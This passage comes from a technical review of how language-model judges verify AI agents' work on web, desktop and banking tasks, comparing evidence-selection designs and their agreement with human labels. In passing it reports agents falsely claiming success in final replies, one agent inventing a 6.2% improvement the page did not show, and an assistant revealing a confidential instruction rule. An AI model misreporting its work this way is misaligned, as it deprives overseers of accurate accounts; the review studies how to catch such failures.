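Other additions did not help. A search tool that fetched the three best-matching pieces of code lowered agreement to 86.1%, and two other search methods also did worse than no search. The projects had only a few hundred lines of code and usually fitted into the model's context whole, so a search could add little. Agreement also fell from 90.2% to 88.5% with a planning module and was 88.0% with a memory of earlier verdicts. The researchers suspect that after marking one requirement as met, the judge was too lenient about the next. The drop is about eight verdicts,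 so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to judge each requirement without relying on earlier verdicts.

With GPT-Pilot, adding evidence from the trajectory raised agreement from 83.9% to 86.6%. Cutting off the beginning of the trajectory left agreement at 86.6%, but cutting off the end lowered it to 82.5%, below the figure with no trajectory. It makes sense to look at late steps when judging whether a file works at the end of the run. The result would not apply to a spending limit, because early payments count as much as late ones.

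Evidence was easy to find in DevAI because its requirements often include the path of the file to check, and the results stay on disk for the judge to open.

### One pool of screenshots

On a live website the evaluator usually has no files to open, so the screenshots have to serve as evidence. The judge that Xue and colleagues built, called WebJudge, starts from the key points described earlier. A model then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold and passes them to a final model call, along with the key points and the full list of the agent's actions. That call returns one verdict for the whole run:

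V = J({r₁, …, rₙ}, E)

All the requirements share a single evidence set, E. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final reply, which often contained false claims of success.

The researchers tested WebJudge on six web agents attempting 300 tasks each, with people labelling every run. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. A judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, which reads all the screenshots together, agreed on 78.7%, and a judge that reads only the last screenshot agreed on 79.5%. As runs by OpenAI's Operator agent grew longer, these two judges agreed with people markedly less often, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps. The researchers also trained a small model only to describe and rate screenshots. Using it for that stage brought average agreement to 87.0%, at a much lower cost.

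WebJudge with o4-mini errs towards rejecting successful runs. Among the runs that Lù and colleagues had collected, 82.0% of those it accepted were real successes, but it rejected many other successes. For one agent on a set of office tasks, people counted 18.4% of runs as successful and WebJudge counted 3.5%. With GPT-4o, its success rates were closer to people's, but it accepted more failed runs.

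Pooling can miss a screenshot that matters only to one minor requirement, because the model rates each screenshot for its relevance to the whole task and this one may fall below the threshold. In the refund task, for example, the model may rate a brief confirmation that finance received the email as unimportant compared with screens full of orders and payments. The overall figures cannot show this weakness.

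### A separate ranking for each requirement

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by ranking the screenshots separately for each criterion on its list. It works through a run in these stages:

1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone.
2. A model rates every screenshot against every criterion, which gives a table of scores called a relevance matrix. One call covers one screenshot and all the criteria, so the calls can run in parallel.
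3. For each criterion, a program keeps the k screenshots with the highest scores.
4. A model records what each of these screenshots shows about the criterion.
5. A model removes conditional criteria that do not apply and corrects assumptions that the screenshots contradict.
6. A model rescores all the criteria together, giving screenshots priority over the agent's own statements. A separate pass looks for side effects that the list does not cover.
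7. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots. Comparing the two sets of scores helps expose invented claims, because a model that has the screenshots from the start may use them to supply evidence that the agent never had. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

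The invented matrix below shows seven screenshots from the refund run, with scores from 0 to 10.

| Screenshot | Refunds total at most €500 | Finance gets a summary | No other changes to customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 12: list of late orders | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 22: €180 refund paid | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Step 58: €190 refund paid | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Step 77: new address saved | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Step 88: eligibility check | 2 | 0 | 2 |
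| Step 101: €170 refund paid | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Step 118: summary sent | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Two rules narrow the selection. If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the program can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. If screenshots tie, the program picks the later one, because it is more likely to show the current state. For the summary, the first rule leaves only step 118, which is all the judge needs.

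The spending limit is harder to check. The three payments tie at 9, so with k = 2 the program keeps only the later two, at steps 58 and 101. The judge adds €190 and €170, gets €360, and passes a run that spent €540. With k = 3, it receives all three payments and reaches the right verdict. The real verifier also gives the model the full list of actions, which might reveal the missing refund, and Rosset and colleagues describe a typical run with k = 5. But an agent that issues eight refunds would still exceed that limit. Rating all the screenshots protects against overlooking one, but a fixed cap removes some of that protection when a requirement needs more than k screenshots. Preferring later screenshots suits conditions that must hold at the end of a run but is wrong for totals.

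Two screenshots are enough to check the ban on other changes, provided the rating is right. Step 77 scores 9, and its screenshot alone proves the violation. If the rating model had mistaken the address form for routine browsing and scored it 2, the program would have chosen steps 58 and 101 instead, and the judge would have seen two ordinary refunds and found nothing wrong.

The ranking also takes many model calls. The typical run had 47 screenshots and three criteria and needed 65 calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots.

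Another design summarises the run before checking the requirements. In *CRATE*, the method of *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026), a model first records the consequence of each step and the evidence for it. The judge then lists the conditions that the task states and checks each one against these notes and the final screen. The notes are much shorter than the raw run and keep the steps in order, so a mid-sized open model can handle them. However, the notes are written before the judge lists the conditions, so they may omit a detail that looked trivial at the time.

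### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The researchers also reran WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2, the model their verifier uses. The table shows agreement on whether the task succeeded. FA is the share of failed runs accepted, and FR is the share of successful runs rejected.

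| Judge | Microsoft set: kappa | FA | FR | Browserbase set: kappa | FA | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |

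A newer model alone did not close the gap. It made both older judges stricter, which removed many false acceptances but added false rejections. On the Microsoft set, WebJudge agreed with people less than before.

The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failed run on the Microsoft set, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones on both sets. This is a good tradeoff for choosing training examples, but it makes an agent's measured success rate much too low. If half the runs succeeded and the judge had the Microsoft-set error rates, the measured rate would be about 35%.

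Part of the strictness comes from the scoring model. When the researchers kept the criteria fixed and changed only that model, GPT-5.1 rejected 14% of the successful runs and accepted 12% of the failed ones, while GPT-5.2 rejected 28% and accepted none. Their overall agreement was similar, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.68.

The figures on both sets may overstate how well the verifier performs. The researchers developed it by repeatedly testing it on the Microsoft runs, so those results are somewhat inflated. On the Browserbase set, the annotators labelled each run twice, once without help and once after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and the table uses the second set of labels.

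The verifier agreed with the annotators much more closely after they had seen its reasoning. Against their unaided labels, its kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had called successful. After they saw its reasoning, kappa rose to 0.63 and the false rejection rate fell to 35%. The annotators had changed 34 of their verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

One explanation is that people had missed real failures. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the run looked sound, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the annotator had assumed that parcel shops offered the usual services, but rechecked and found that no screenshot showed them. These look like corrections. But people may also defer to a detailed and confident explanation,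 and no independent group checked the revised labels.

The researchers conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This holds for the labels the two annotators revised after seeing the verifier's reasoning, where their kappa with each other was 0.53. For their original labels it was 0.57, well above the verifier's kappa of 0.39 with the annotators. The verifier's low false acceptance rate is a more reliable result, since it was 5% even against the original labels.

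These results don't isolate the effect of ranking screenshots. Rosset and colleagues credit the gains to the whole design, and estimate informally that better criteria alone accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa. They did not test the finished verifier with a pooled set of screenshots in place of the separate rankings. WebJudge on GPT-5.2 is the closest comparison, but it also lacks the scored criteria and the second scoring pass.

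### How often a search misses something

Overall agreement does not show whether a judge had all the evidence it needed. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, but for questions about an agent's past work rather than for requirements. They took 1,207 logs of simulated work on a computer and had a model write 2,000 questions, each tied to the exact passages that hold the answer. A search system had to fit all the passages for a question into 2,048 tokens, while the tool inputs and outputs alone came to roughly 40,000 tokens per run.

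The search returned all the evidence for 72.8% of the questions when the researchers cut the text at the boundaries of each tool input and output, and for 58.8% when they cut the same text into fixed-length windows. The fixed windows did worse mainly because they filled the token limit with neighbouring text; they rarely split a needed passage. Many of the pieces cut at boundaries were short, so evidence from more places fitted within the limit. This advantage disappeared when the system returned a fixed number of pieces instead of a fixed amount of text.

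Linking related steps, such as when a file name in one tool's output reappeared in a later command, further raised the share of questions with complete evidence, to 78.4%. Questions that needed facts from several events improved the most, from 50.2% to 63.0%, but more than a third of them still lacked complete evidence. Checking a spending limit or an ordering rule also requires facts from several events. A judge with room for more than 2,048 tokens would miss less, so these exact rates should not be generalized.

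The researchers also had a model answer questions using what the search had found. It was right 52.4% of the time when the evidence was incomplete, compared with 1.7% when it had no evidence. Some of the annotated passages may have been unnecessary, and a model can sometimes guess what is missing. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that a judge's search was complete. For example, a judge that finds only two of three refunds and adds them up to €360 will still reach the right verdict if the third refund is small.

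Finding the decisive step does not guarantee a correct verdict. When Zhang and colleagues gave their system extra information about candidate steps in tests on long failed runs, the evidence included the true source of the failure more often, but the system's accuracy in naming it improved by less.

### Searching until the evidence settles the question

The judges described so far select their evidence once and then decide, while newer designs also check for missing evidence. In *OS-Themis* (2026), one model selects key steps of a run as milestones, and another marks each one as passed or failed. A reviewing model then checks whether the selection is complete and sends it back if necessary. A final model judges the run.

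Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, a system from Google and the University of Hong Kong, go further and let the judge choose each search in the light of the last. If a screenshot shows the edited text but not whether the agent saved it, the judge can open the file. Each requirement ends up as met, unmet or unknown, and fixed rules decide which:

- **Met:** the judge needs an actual observation of the result, such as a file or a screenshot taken after the action. The agent's statement that it has finished does not count. On a live machine one lasting record is enough, but on a recording every completed search must support the verdict.
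- **Unmet:** the judge needs evidence against the requirement from at least two separate checks.
- **Unknown:** the evidence meets neither standard.

A run succeeds if it meets every mandatory requirement and fails if it misses any. If the evidence doesn't show which happened, the judge can abstain. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies a similar standard to the agent's own answer. It counts a correct answer that the agent never verified on the website as a task success, but not as a grounded one.

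On live machines, VeriCUA reached a decision on 82% of runs in the AndroidWorld benchmark, 78% in OSWorld and 70% in ScienceBoard, a set of scientific software tasks. Those decisions were correct 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6% of the time, respectively. If every abstention counts as a rejection, VeriCUA accepted 7.7% of the failed AndroidWorld runs, compared with 15.4% for a judge that read the supplied screenshots once.

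Sun and colleagues also compared four judges on recorded runs, using the same Gemini model for each. The table includes a difficult subset and gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs.

| Judge | How it uses evidence | All runs: accuracy | Difficult runs: accuracy | Difficult runs: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | Reads the supplied observations once | 82.2% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
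| CUAJudge | Checks a list of key points against sampled screenshots in one call | 83.7% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| OS-Themis | Checks and reviews milestones | 80.2% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| VeriCUA | Searches for evidence on each requirement | 87.2% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

The checklist and milestone judges did not consistently beat the single reading. On the difficult runs, they had higher accuracy but lower balanced accuracy. VeriCUA led on every measure, and it stayed ahead of TRM and CUAJudge in accuracy when the researchers limited all three to a similar amount of work. A list of requirements seems to help most when the judge can also look for the evidence, although VeriCUA also uses different rules of proof, which may explain part of its lead.

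The rule that one lasting record is enough works better for checking that the agent saved a file than for checking that it obeyed a ban. VeriCUA can find any change that remains by comparing the final state with a snapshot from before the run, without searching every step. But a change that the agent reversed will show up only in the trajectory.

A search is also limited to what was recorded. In 23% of the recorded runs from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, VeriCUA could not determine from the available material whether the requirements were met. In those cases it used the verdict the model had given after a single reading, before the search began.

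## How accurate a single requirement verdict is

A judge with the right requirement and the right evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, give an example based on a real run. A user asked a coding assistant for a secret key. The assistant refused, but cited a confidential rule from its instructions as the reason. It was required not to quote or paraphrase those instructions, yet the judge marked this requirement as met because the assistant had kept the key secret.

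In recent tests, strong judges got about 4% to 11% of single requirements wrong. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had three experts grade each piece of work, and its judge differed from their majority verdict on 3.8% of requirements. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone according to a user's preferences, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of requirements (kappa 0.89). Peng and colleagues had 18 models give 2,458 verdicts on single requirements. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and 89.4% on coding agents' trajectories averaging 49,400 tokens.

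These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree. The experts in *MKA* agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, so the judge there was clearly worse than a person. On the coding trajectories, human annotators matched the final labels only 90.5% of the time on average, even though their own verdicts had helped form those labels. The best model was about as accurate as the annotators.

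### Two bankers and 2,464 requirements

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges on the same work. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, contains 24 tasks drawn at random from a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. Such a task takes a banker five hours on average. The agent gets a folder of files and access to market data and company filings, and must produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Each task has between 67 and 128 requirements, with a median of 104.

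The dataset has one run per task, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. Two practising investment bankers independently opened the files and judged every requirement. They agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 requirements, with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. By the final labels, the agents had met 1,633 requirements (66.3%).

A judge that marked everything as met would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without catching a single failure. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers treat "unmet" as the positive class and report F1:

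F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Marking everything as met scores 0, and marking everything as unmet scores 0.504.

The four judges work from different evidence:

- **AutoRubric** gives a model the full trajectory, including tool outputs, and makes a separate call for each requirement. The model cannot open the finished files.
- **Archipelago** compares the file system before and after the run, extracts the contents of changed documents, and makes a separate call for each requirement.
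- **Agent-as-a-Judge**, the system that Zhuge and colleagues built for software projects, finds and reads files in a planned series of steps.
- **Gandalf**, which Dücker and colleagues built themselves, is an agent with a terminal. It works on a copy of the agent's files, opens them in their original formats, runs code on them, and decides what to look at next.

The table gives results for all four running on Gemini 3 Flash. OpenClaw is the researchers' second dataset, with 396 requirements over 24 personal-assistant tasks. The error rate is the share of requirements judged wrongly, and the cost covers one pass over all 24 tasks.

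| Judge | Banking: error | F1 | Cost | OpenClaw: error | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 | 5.3% | 0.955 | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 | 21.8% | 0.842 | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 0.80–0.86 (implied by the error rate) | $80.92 | 7.6% | 0.934 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 | 19.8% | 0.827 | $12.12 |

F1 is not comparable between the two datasets, because most OpenClaw requirements are unmet and marking everything as unmet would score 0.747 there.

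On the banking tasks, Gandalf's lead over Archipelago in F1 is too small to be sure of, but Gandalf cost about a fifth as much. The same researchers designed Gandalf and the test, which would be a reason for caution if another team had not built a very similar judge. That judge, RewardKit, was developed at about the same time and also lets an agent inspect the files as it sees fit. With each of four models, RewardKit's F1 was within 0.012 of Gandalf's, and it cost 24% to 44% less. So the general approach seems to work, and Gandalf's own refinements may matter little. Removing the written banking guidance, the market-data tools or both left F1 between 0.873 and 0.881. One likely reason is that the agents had already saved the market data they used, and many requirements state the expected figure.

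### The same F1 with different errors

F1 also doesn't show whether a judge errs by being too lenient or too strict. The next table, calculated from the researchers' error counts, shows how often each judge accepted an unmet requirement (FA) or rejected a met one (FR), and the overall score it would have given the agents. The true score is 66.3%.

| Judge and model | FA | FR | Share marked as met |
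|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 7% | 66.4% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 3% | 16% | 56.4% |
| Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 10% | 63.9% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 10% | 71.8% |

Gandalf's F1 is nearly the same with either model (0.864 and 0.849), but the second model lowers the agents' score by ten points. The first model's score is almost exactly right only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. About twice as many requirements were met as unmet, and the model was about half as likely to misjudge a met requirement as an unmet one. The same judge would give a perfect run about 93%, because with no unmet requirements, nothing would offset its errors on the met ones.

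### What the trajectory can settle

Archipelago came second on the banking tasks but had the highest error rate on OpenClaw, where it rejected about half of the requirements that people judged met. In OpenClaw, the agent sends messages, creates calendar events and makes bookings. These changes happen inside applications and may leave no trace in the files that Archipelago compares, so it often had no evidence of work the agent had done.

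AutoRubric moved the other way, from third place to second. When an agent sends a message, the trajectory contains the call and usually the application's response, which is often all the judge needs. But if the agent writes a program that builds a spreadsheet, the trajectory contains the program and may not show the spreadsheet as a banker would see it.

Error rates on the banking tasks also varied by type of check:

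| What the judge has to do | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a stated figure with its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Confirm that sections, files and columns exist | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
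| Check titles, headers and labels | 9.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Check disclosures and written claims | 10.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Check accounting signs and conventions | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Inspect layout and visual style | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |

The table only partly supports Dücker and colleagues' view that AutoRubric does worst where the answer depends on how the document turned out, and best where a single recorded action settles it. AutoRubric falls well behind Gandalf on recalculated figures and accounting conventions. But some checks are hard for current models whatever evidence they have. On visual style, AutoRubric got 17.0% wrong without the files and Gandalf got 16.1% wrong with them, so missing files explain little of AutoRubric's error rate there. AutoRubric was even slightly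 better than Gandalf at tracing values across files.

For most requirements, the logical form and the kind of result suggest where to look for evidence. Checking the order of events, or changes that the agent later undid, requires the trajectory, as in the refund task. The final state is better for confirming that a spreadsheet's formulas still work or that an account has the right balance. A call to a payment tool proves only that the agent tried to pay, unless the tool's response or the account confirms the payment.

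A log kept by the service is a useful third source. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks with 2,159 requirements, uses the recorded run, the services' logs and snapshots of the environment, and does not rely on the agent's report. For example, a script can search a service's log for a forbidden action. The benchmark also stores the evidence behind each verdict so a person can check it later.

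### How many requirements to judge at once

Gandalf normally judges about half of a task's requirements in one session, so it can reuse what it has already read. Dücker and colleagues varied the number of requirements per session, using Gemini 3 Flash:

| Requirements per session | F1 | Cost for 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| about 51 (two sessions per task) | 0.862 | $10.16 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
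| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

The cost rises sevenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while F1 barely changes. The best score came from 16 per session, but the differences are small enough that a different number might score best on another set of tasks. There is little reason to go below 16 with a judge of this kind.

The cost is much higher when a judge has to reread everything for each requirement. Dücker and colleagues also tried AutoRubric with GPT-5.4, a more expensive model, and stopped after one task cost $189. AutoRubric resent the whole trajectory for every requirement, at about 357,000 input tokens each time, which would come to some 37 million tokens for a task with 104 requirements. Gandalf judged all 24 tasks with GPT-5.4 for $49.46, and the agents' own runs cost $14.36 in total.

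Judging each requirement separately adds less cost when the material is short than when it is long. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used AutoRubric, which they created, on essays, chat replies and similar texts. Separate calls increased the cost far less than they increased the number of requests. They used separate calls to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

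Other experiments found that grouping requirements does more harm than it did with Gandalf. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements into one call about a coding trajectory, all six models they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. On the shorter research reports, accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that grouping lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Grouping also made a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient, especially towards requirements in roughly the first two-thirds of the list.

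The results probably differ because Gandalf can go back to a file for each requirement, even with 50 on its list, while the models that Peng and colleagues tested had to make all their decisions in one response to a long record. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so this is only a guess. Still, it suggests that a judge with tools can assess requirements in groups, preferably those that depend on the same files, while a judge that gets a long trajectory in its prompt should assess them one at a time if the budget allows.

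### Screenshots against coded checks

A program can check some requirements without a language model. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with code that checks the work by reading each application's files, databases or internal state. They compared this code with a language-model judge on 120 completed runs that people had also labelled.

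The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to matter for each requirement. It then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. Both methods used the same list of requirements.

| | Language-model judge | Coded checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on single requirements | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Task verdicts that matched people's | 95 of 120 (79%) | 113 of 120 (94%) |

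Many of the judge's mistakes came from details that are hard to see. In one run, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looked almost right, but a program could read each cell's contents. In another run, the decisive evidence was an error message in a terminal and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only the part of the terminal visible at that moment.

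The comparison favours code in two ways. Wei and colleagues had already repaired faults in their checks, and they left out 17 tasks that code could not judge reliably. In a drawing program, for instance, code can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. The results show that code is better where it can read the answer from the application, not that it could replace the judge everywhere.

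### How small errors add up

The two methods are five percentage points apart on single requirements but 15 apart on whole tasks. The gap grows because a task counts as a success only if the run meets every requirement, so one wrong verdict can change the result.

Suppose a task has n requirements and the judge gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all the verdicts are right is pⁿ. For five requirements:

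- Language-model judge: 0.922⁵ ≈ 0.67
- Coded checks: 0.973⁵ ≈ 0.87

So the judge makes at least one mistake in about a third of tasks, and the code does in about an eighth. But the task verdict can still be right. If a run misses two requirements and the judge marks only one of them unmet, the run still fails. A wrong "unmet" verdict also doesn't change the result of a run that has already failed.

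If a run misses u of its n requirements, the judge gives the wrong task verdict only when it marks all n as met, which means it is wrong about u of them and right about the rest. If each requirement verdict is independently correct with probability p, whether or not the requirement is met, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᵘ × pⁿ⁻ᵘ. The table shows the chance of a correct task verdict with five requirements.

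| The run really | Judge, 92.2% per requirement | Code, 97.3% per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| meets all five | 67% | 87% |
| misses one | 94% | 98% |
| misses two | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Nearly all the runs misjudged because of these errors are successful ones. To be judged correctly, a successful run needs five correct verdicts, while a failed run usually needs only one "unmet", so a judge with no bias towards strictness on single requirements becomes strict about whole tasks. The judge may also be right to fail a run but give the wrong reason, by missing the real fault and reporting one that doesn't exist. This doesn't affect the success rate, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the agent.

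The effect becomes extreme with long lists. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash rejected about 7% of the met requirements in the banking tasks. If its errors were independent, a perfect run on a task with 104 requirements would pass all of them less than once in a thousand attempts. An all-or-nothing verdict is useless at that length unless the judge is far more accurate or only a few essential requirements decide the outcome. A partial score is much less affected, since a few wrong verdicts out of 104 barely change it.

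### Why independence is only an approximation

Real errors tend to come in clusters. In one OpenComputer task, the agent had to import, tag and rate three photos. It met all ten requirements, but the checking program looked for the tags in the wrong database and marked four requirements as unmet. All four errors fell in one run, whereas four separate faults could have caused wrong verdicts in four runs.

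A language-model judge can make the same kind of mistake by misreading one screenshot that several requirements depend on. Rosset and colleagues warn of a similar effect when requirements depend on each other.

When errors cluster, more runs have no errors at all. If the judge's five verdicts on a task were always right or wrong together, all five would be right in 92.2% of tasks instead of 67%. The true figure is probably between the two. *OpenComputer* has 6.9 checks per task on average, so if errors were independent, every verdict would be right in about 57% of tasks for the judge and 83% for the code. The task verdicts were right in 79% and 94% of cases. Clustering may explain some of the difference, but so may failed runs where the task verdict was right despite a mistake on an individual check, and the published figures do not separate the two.

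*iPrefBench* also suggests that errors on single requirements do not simply add up across a task. Two language-model judges agreed on 95.9% of single requirements and 96.4% of task verdicts. If their disagreements on requirements had been independent, they would usually have agreed on a smaller share of task verdicts than of requirements.

Some requirements are also harder to judge than others, as the banking results show. The judge will reach a wrong task verdict far more often when a task has five requirements about visual style than when it has five about stated figures, even if the judge's average accuracy is the same. The reliability of task verdicts should therefore be measured directly, on whole tasks that people have labelled, and not calculated from an average.

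### Asking again, or asking another model

Repeating a judgment can reduce random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), two verdicts by the same judge on the same requirement agreed about 95% of the time. When Peng and colleagues took a majority vote over several verdicts from one model, accuracy improved, especially on coding trajectories. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

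A different model might catch such a mistake, but the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. On coding trajectories, the overlap between two models' errors averaged 20.6%, which the researchers consider surprisingly low but which is higher than chance alone would produce. If two judges each got 13% of requirements wrong independently, they would share about 7% of all the errors either one made. So the models tend to fail on the same requirements, though each also makes many errors of its own.

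Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger similarity between judges' errors on essays, chat replies and other short texts. They compared three language-model judges with Jev, a much cheaper model that picks from fixed answers and returns probabilities without explanation. Where Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model therefore saved money but added at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge. Many of these texts call for marks on a scale, and the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, which would make all the models wrong in the same way. Requirements about an agent's actions depend less on such conventions.

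### Requirements that are half met

Suppose the refund agent sends finance a summary that leaves out one of the three refunds. The judge can mark the requirement met or unmet, or give half credit if the scale has a middle grade.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a three-grade and a two-grade scale on research reports written by AI agents. The benchmark has 101 questions and 2,593 requirements, all written by people. On the three-grade scale, a requirement earns 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if the report partially satisfies it, and 0 if not. The two-grade scale counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Nine experts graded 303 reports, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of three language-model judges.

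Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade, was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades but only between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative.

The drop of about 20 points overstates the problem, because three grades are harder to match by chance than two. Random guessing among equally common grades would score about 0.33 with three grades and 0.5 with two. The best judge still gets only about 35% of the way from chance to a perfect score with three grades, compared with about 52% with two, so the middle grade does seem to cause real disagreement.

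Removing the middle grade lowered all three agents' scores but didn't change their ranking. Google's research agent scored 67.7% with three grades and 61.5% with two, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%.

Three grades can work better when the rubric describes each one. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies which of two conflicting values an agent favours, such as security or independence. Its judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2, using a written description of the behaviour that earns each score. Three psychologists scored 100 trajectories with the same rubrics. The judge matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and the average difference was 0.09 points, so most disagreements must have been by a single grade. These results are not directly comparable with the macro F1 figures, but they are too good to justify dismissing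 graded verdicts altogether.

In the most common disagreement, the judge gave full credit (2) for something people graded as half done (1). Limiting judges to yes or no does not prevent this error. Peng and colleagues did so and also found that models often accepted partial evidence as full proof. The opposite error was adding conditions that were not in the requirement. GPT-5.4 often did this on coding trajectories, for example by treating an optional step as required or enforcing a rule whose condition had never arisen.

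Telling the judge to be strict does not reliably make it more accurate. In the same study, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete proof raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding trajectories by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

Splitting the requirement is usually better. "Finance gets a correct summary" could become three items: the agent sent a summary, the summary lists every refund, and the amounts are right. The judge can answer each with yes or no, and the score still credits partial work. But if the run must meet every requirement to succeed, splitting also gives the judge three chances to reject a good summary instead of one. If the judge is right 92.2% of the time on each item and its errors are independent, a perfect summary would pass all three only 78% of the time. Splitting therefore helps only if the narrower questions are easier to answer correctly or the result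 is a partial score.

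## Whether requirement lists catch more failures than windows

The case for judging by requirement, and not window by window, rests on four premises:

1. A run fails when it breaks one of the task's requirements.
2. The evidence of a broken requirement often lies in steps too far apart to fall in one window.
3. A judge that starts from the requirement can find those steps.
4. The list of requirements leaves out little that matters.

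If the first three are true, a requirement judge catches some failures that a window judge misses. It still may not catch more in total, because a window judge may catch failures that the list omits. The number of those failures depends on how complete the list is.

### Objections and replies

When someone is deciding whether to accept an agent's work, a failed run has almost by definition broken a requirement. But people also judge runs to find out how an agent goes wrong, and many errors break no requirement, which makes this premise too narrow for diagnosis. For example, an agent may call a tool with malformed arguments, get an error message and try again. However, a judge that reports every error will report many that did not decide the outcome, like most of those in *TRAJDEBUG*.

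It is harder to say how often the evidence spans windows. Hu and colleagues found that errors in computer-use runs spread for a median of 17 steps before they became visible. If windows are 30 steps long, two steps 17 apart fall in different windows for 17 of the 30 possible boundary positions, or 57%. The split does no harm if the judge can recognise the error where it happens. Another objection is that a model may not need the record split at all. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), judges tended to do better on longer trajectories in two benchmarks of web and desktop tasks. That is a reason to read the whole record when it fits, and it counts equally against using windows and selecting evidence.

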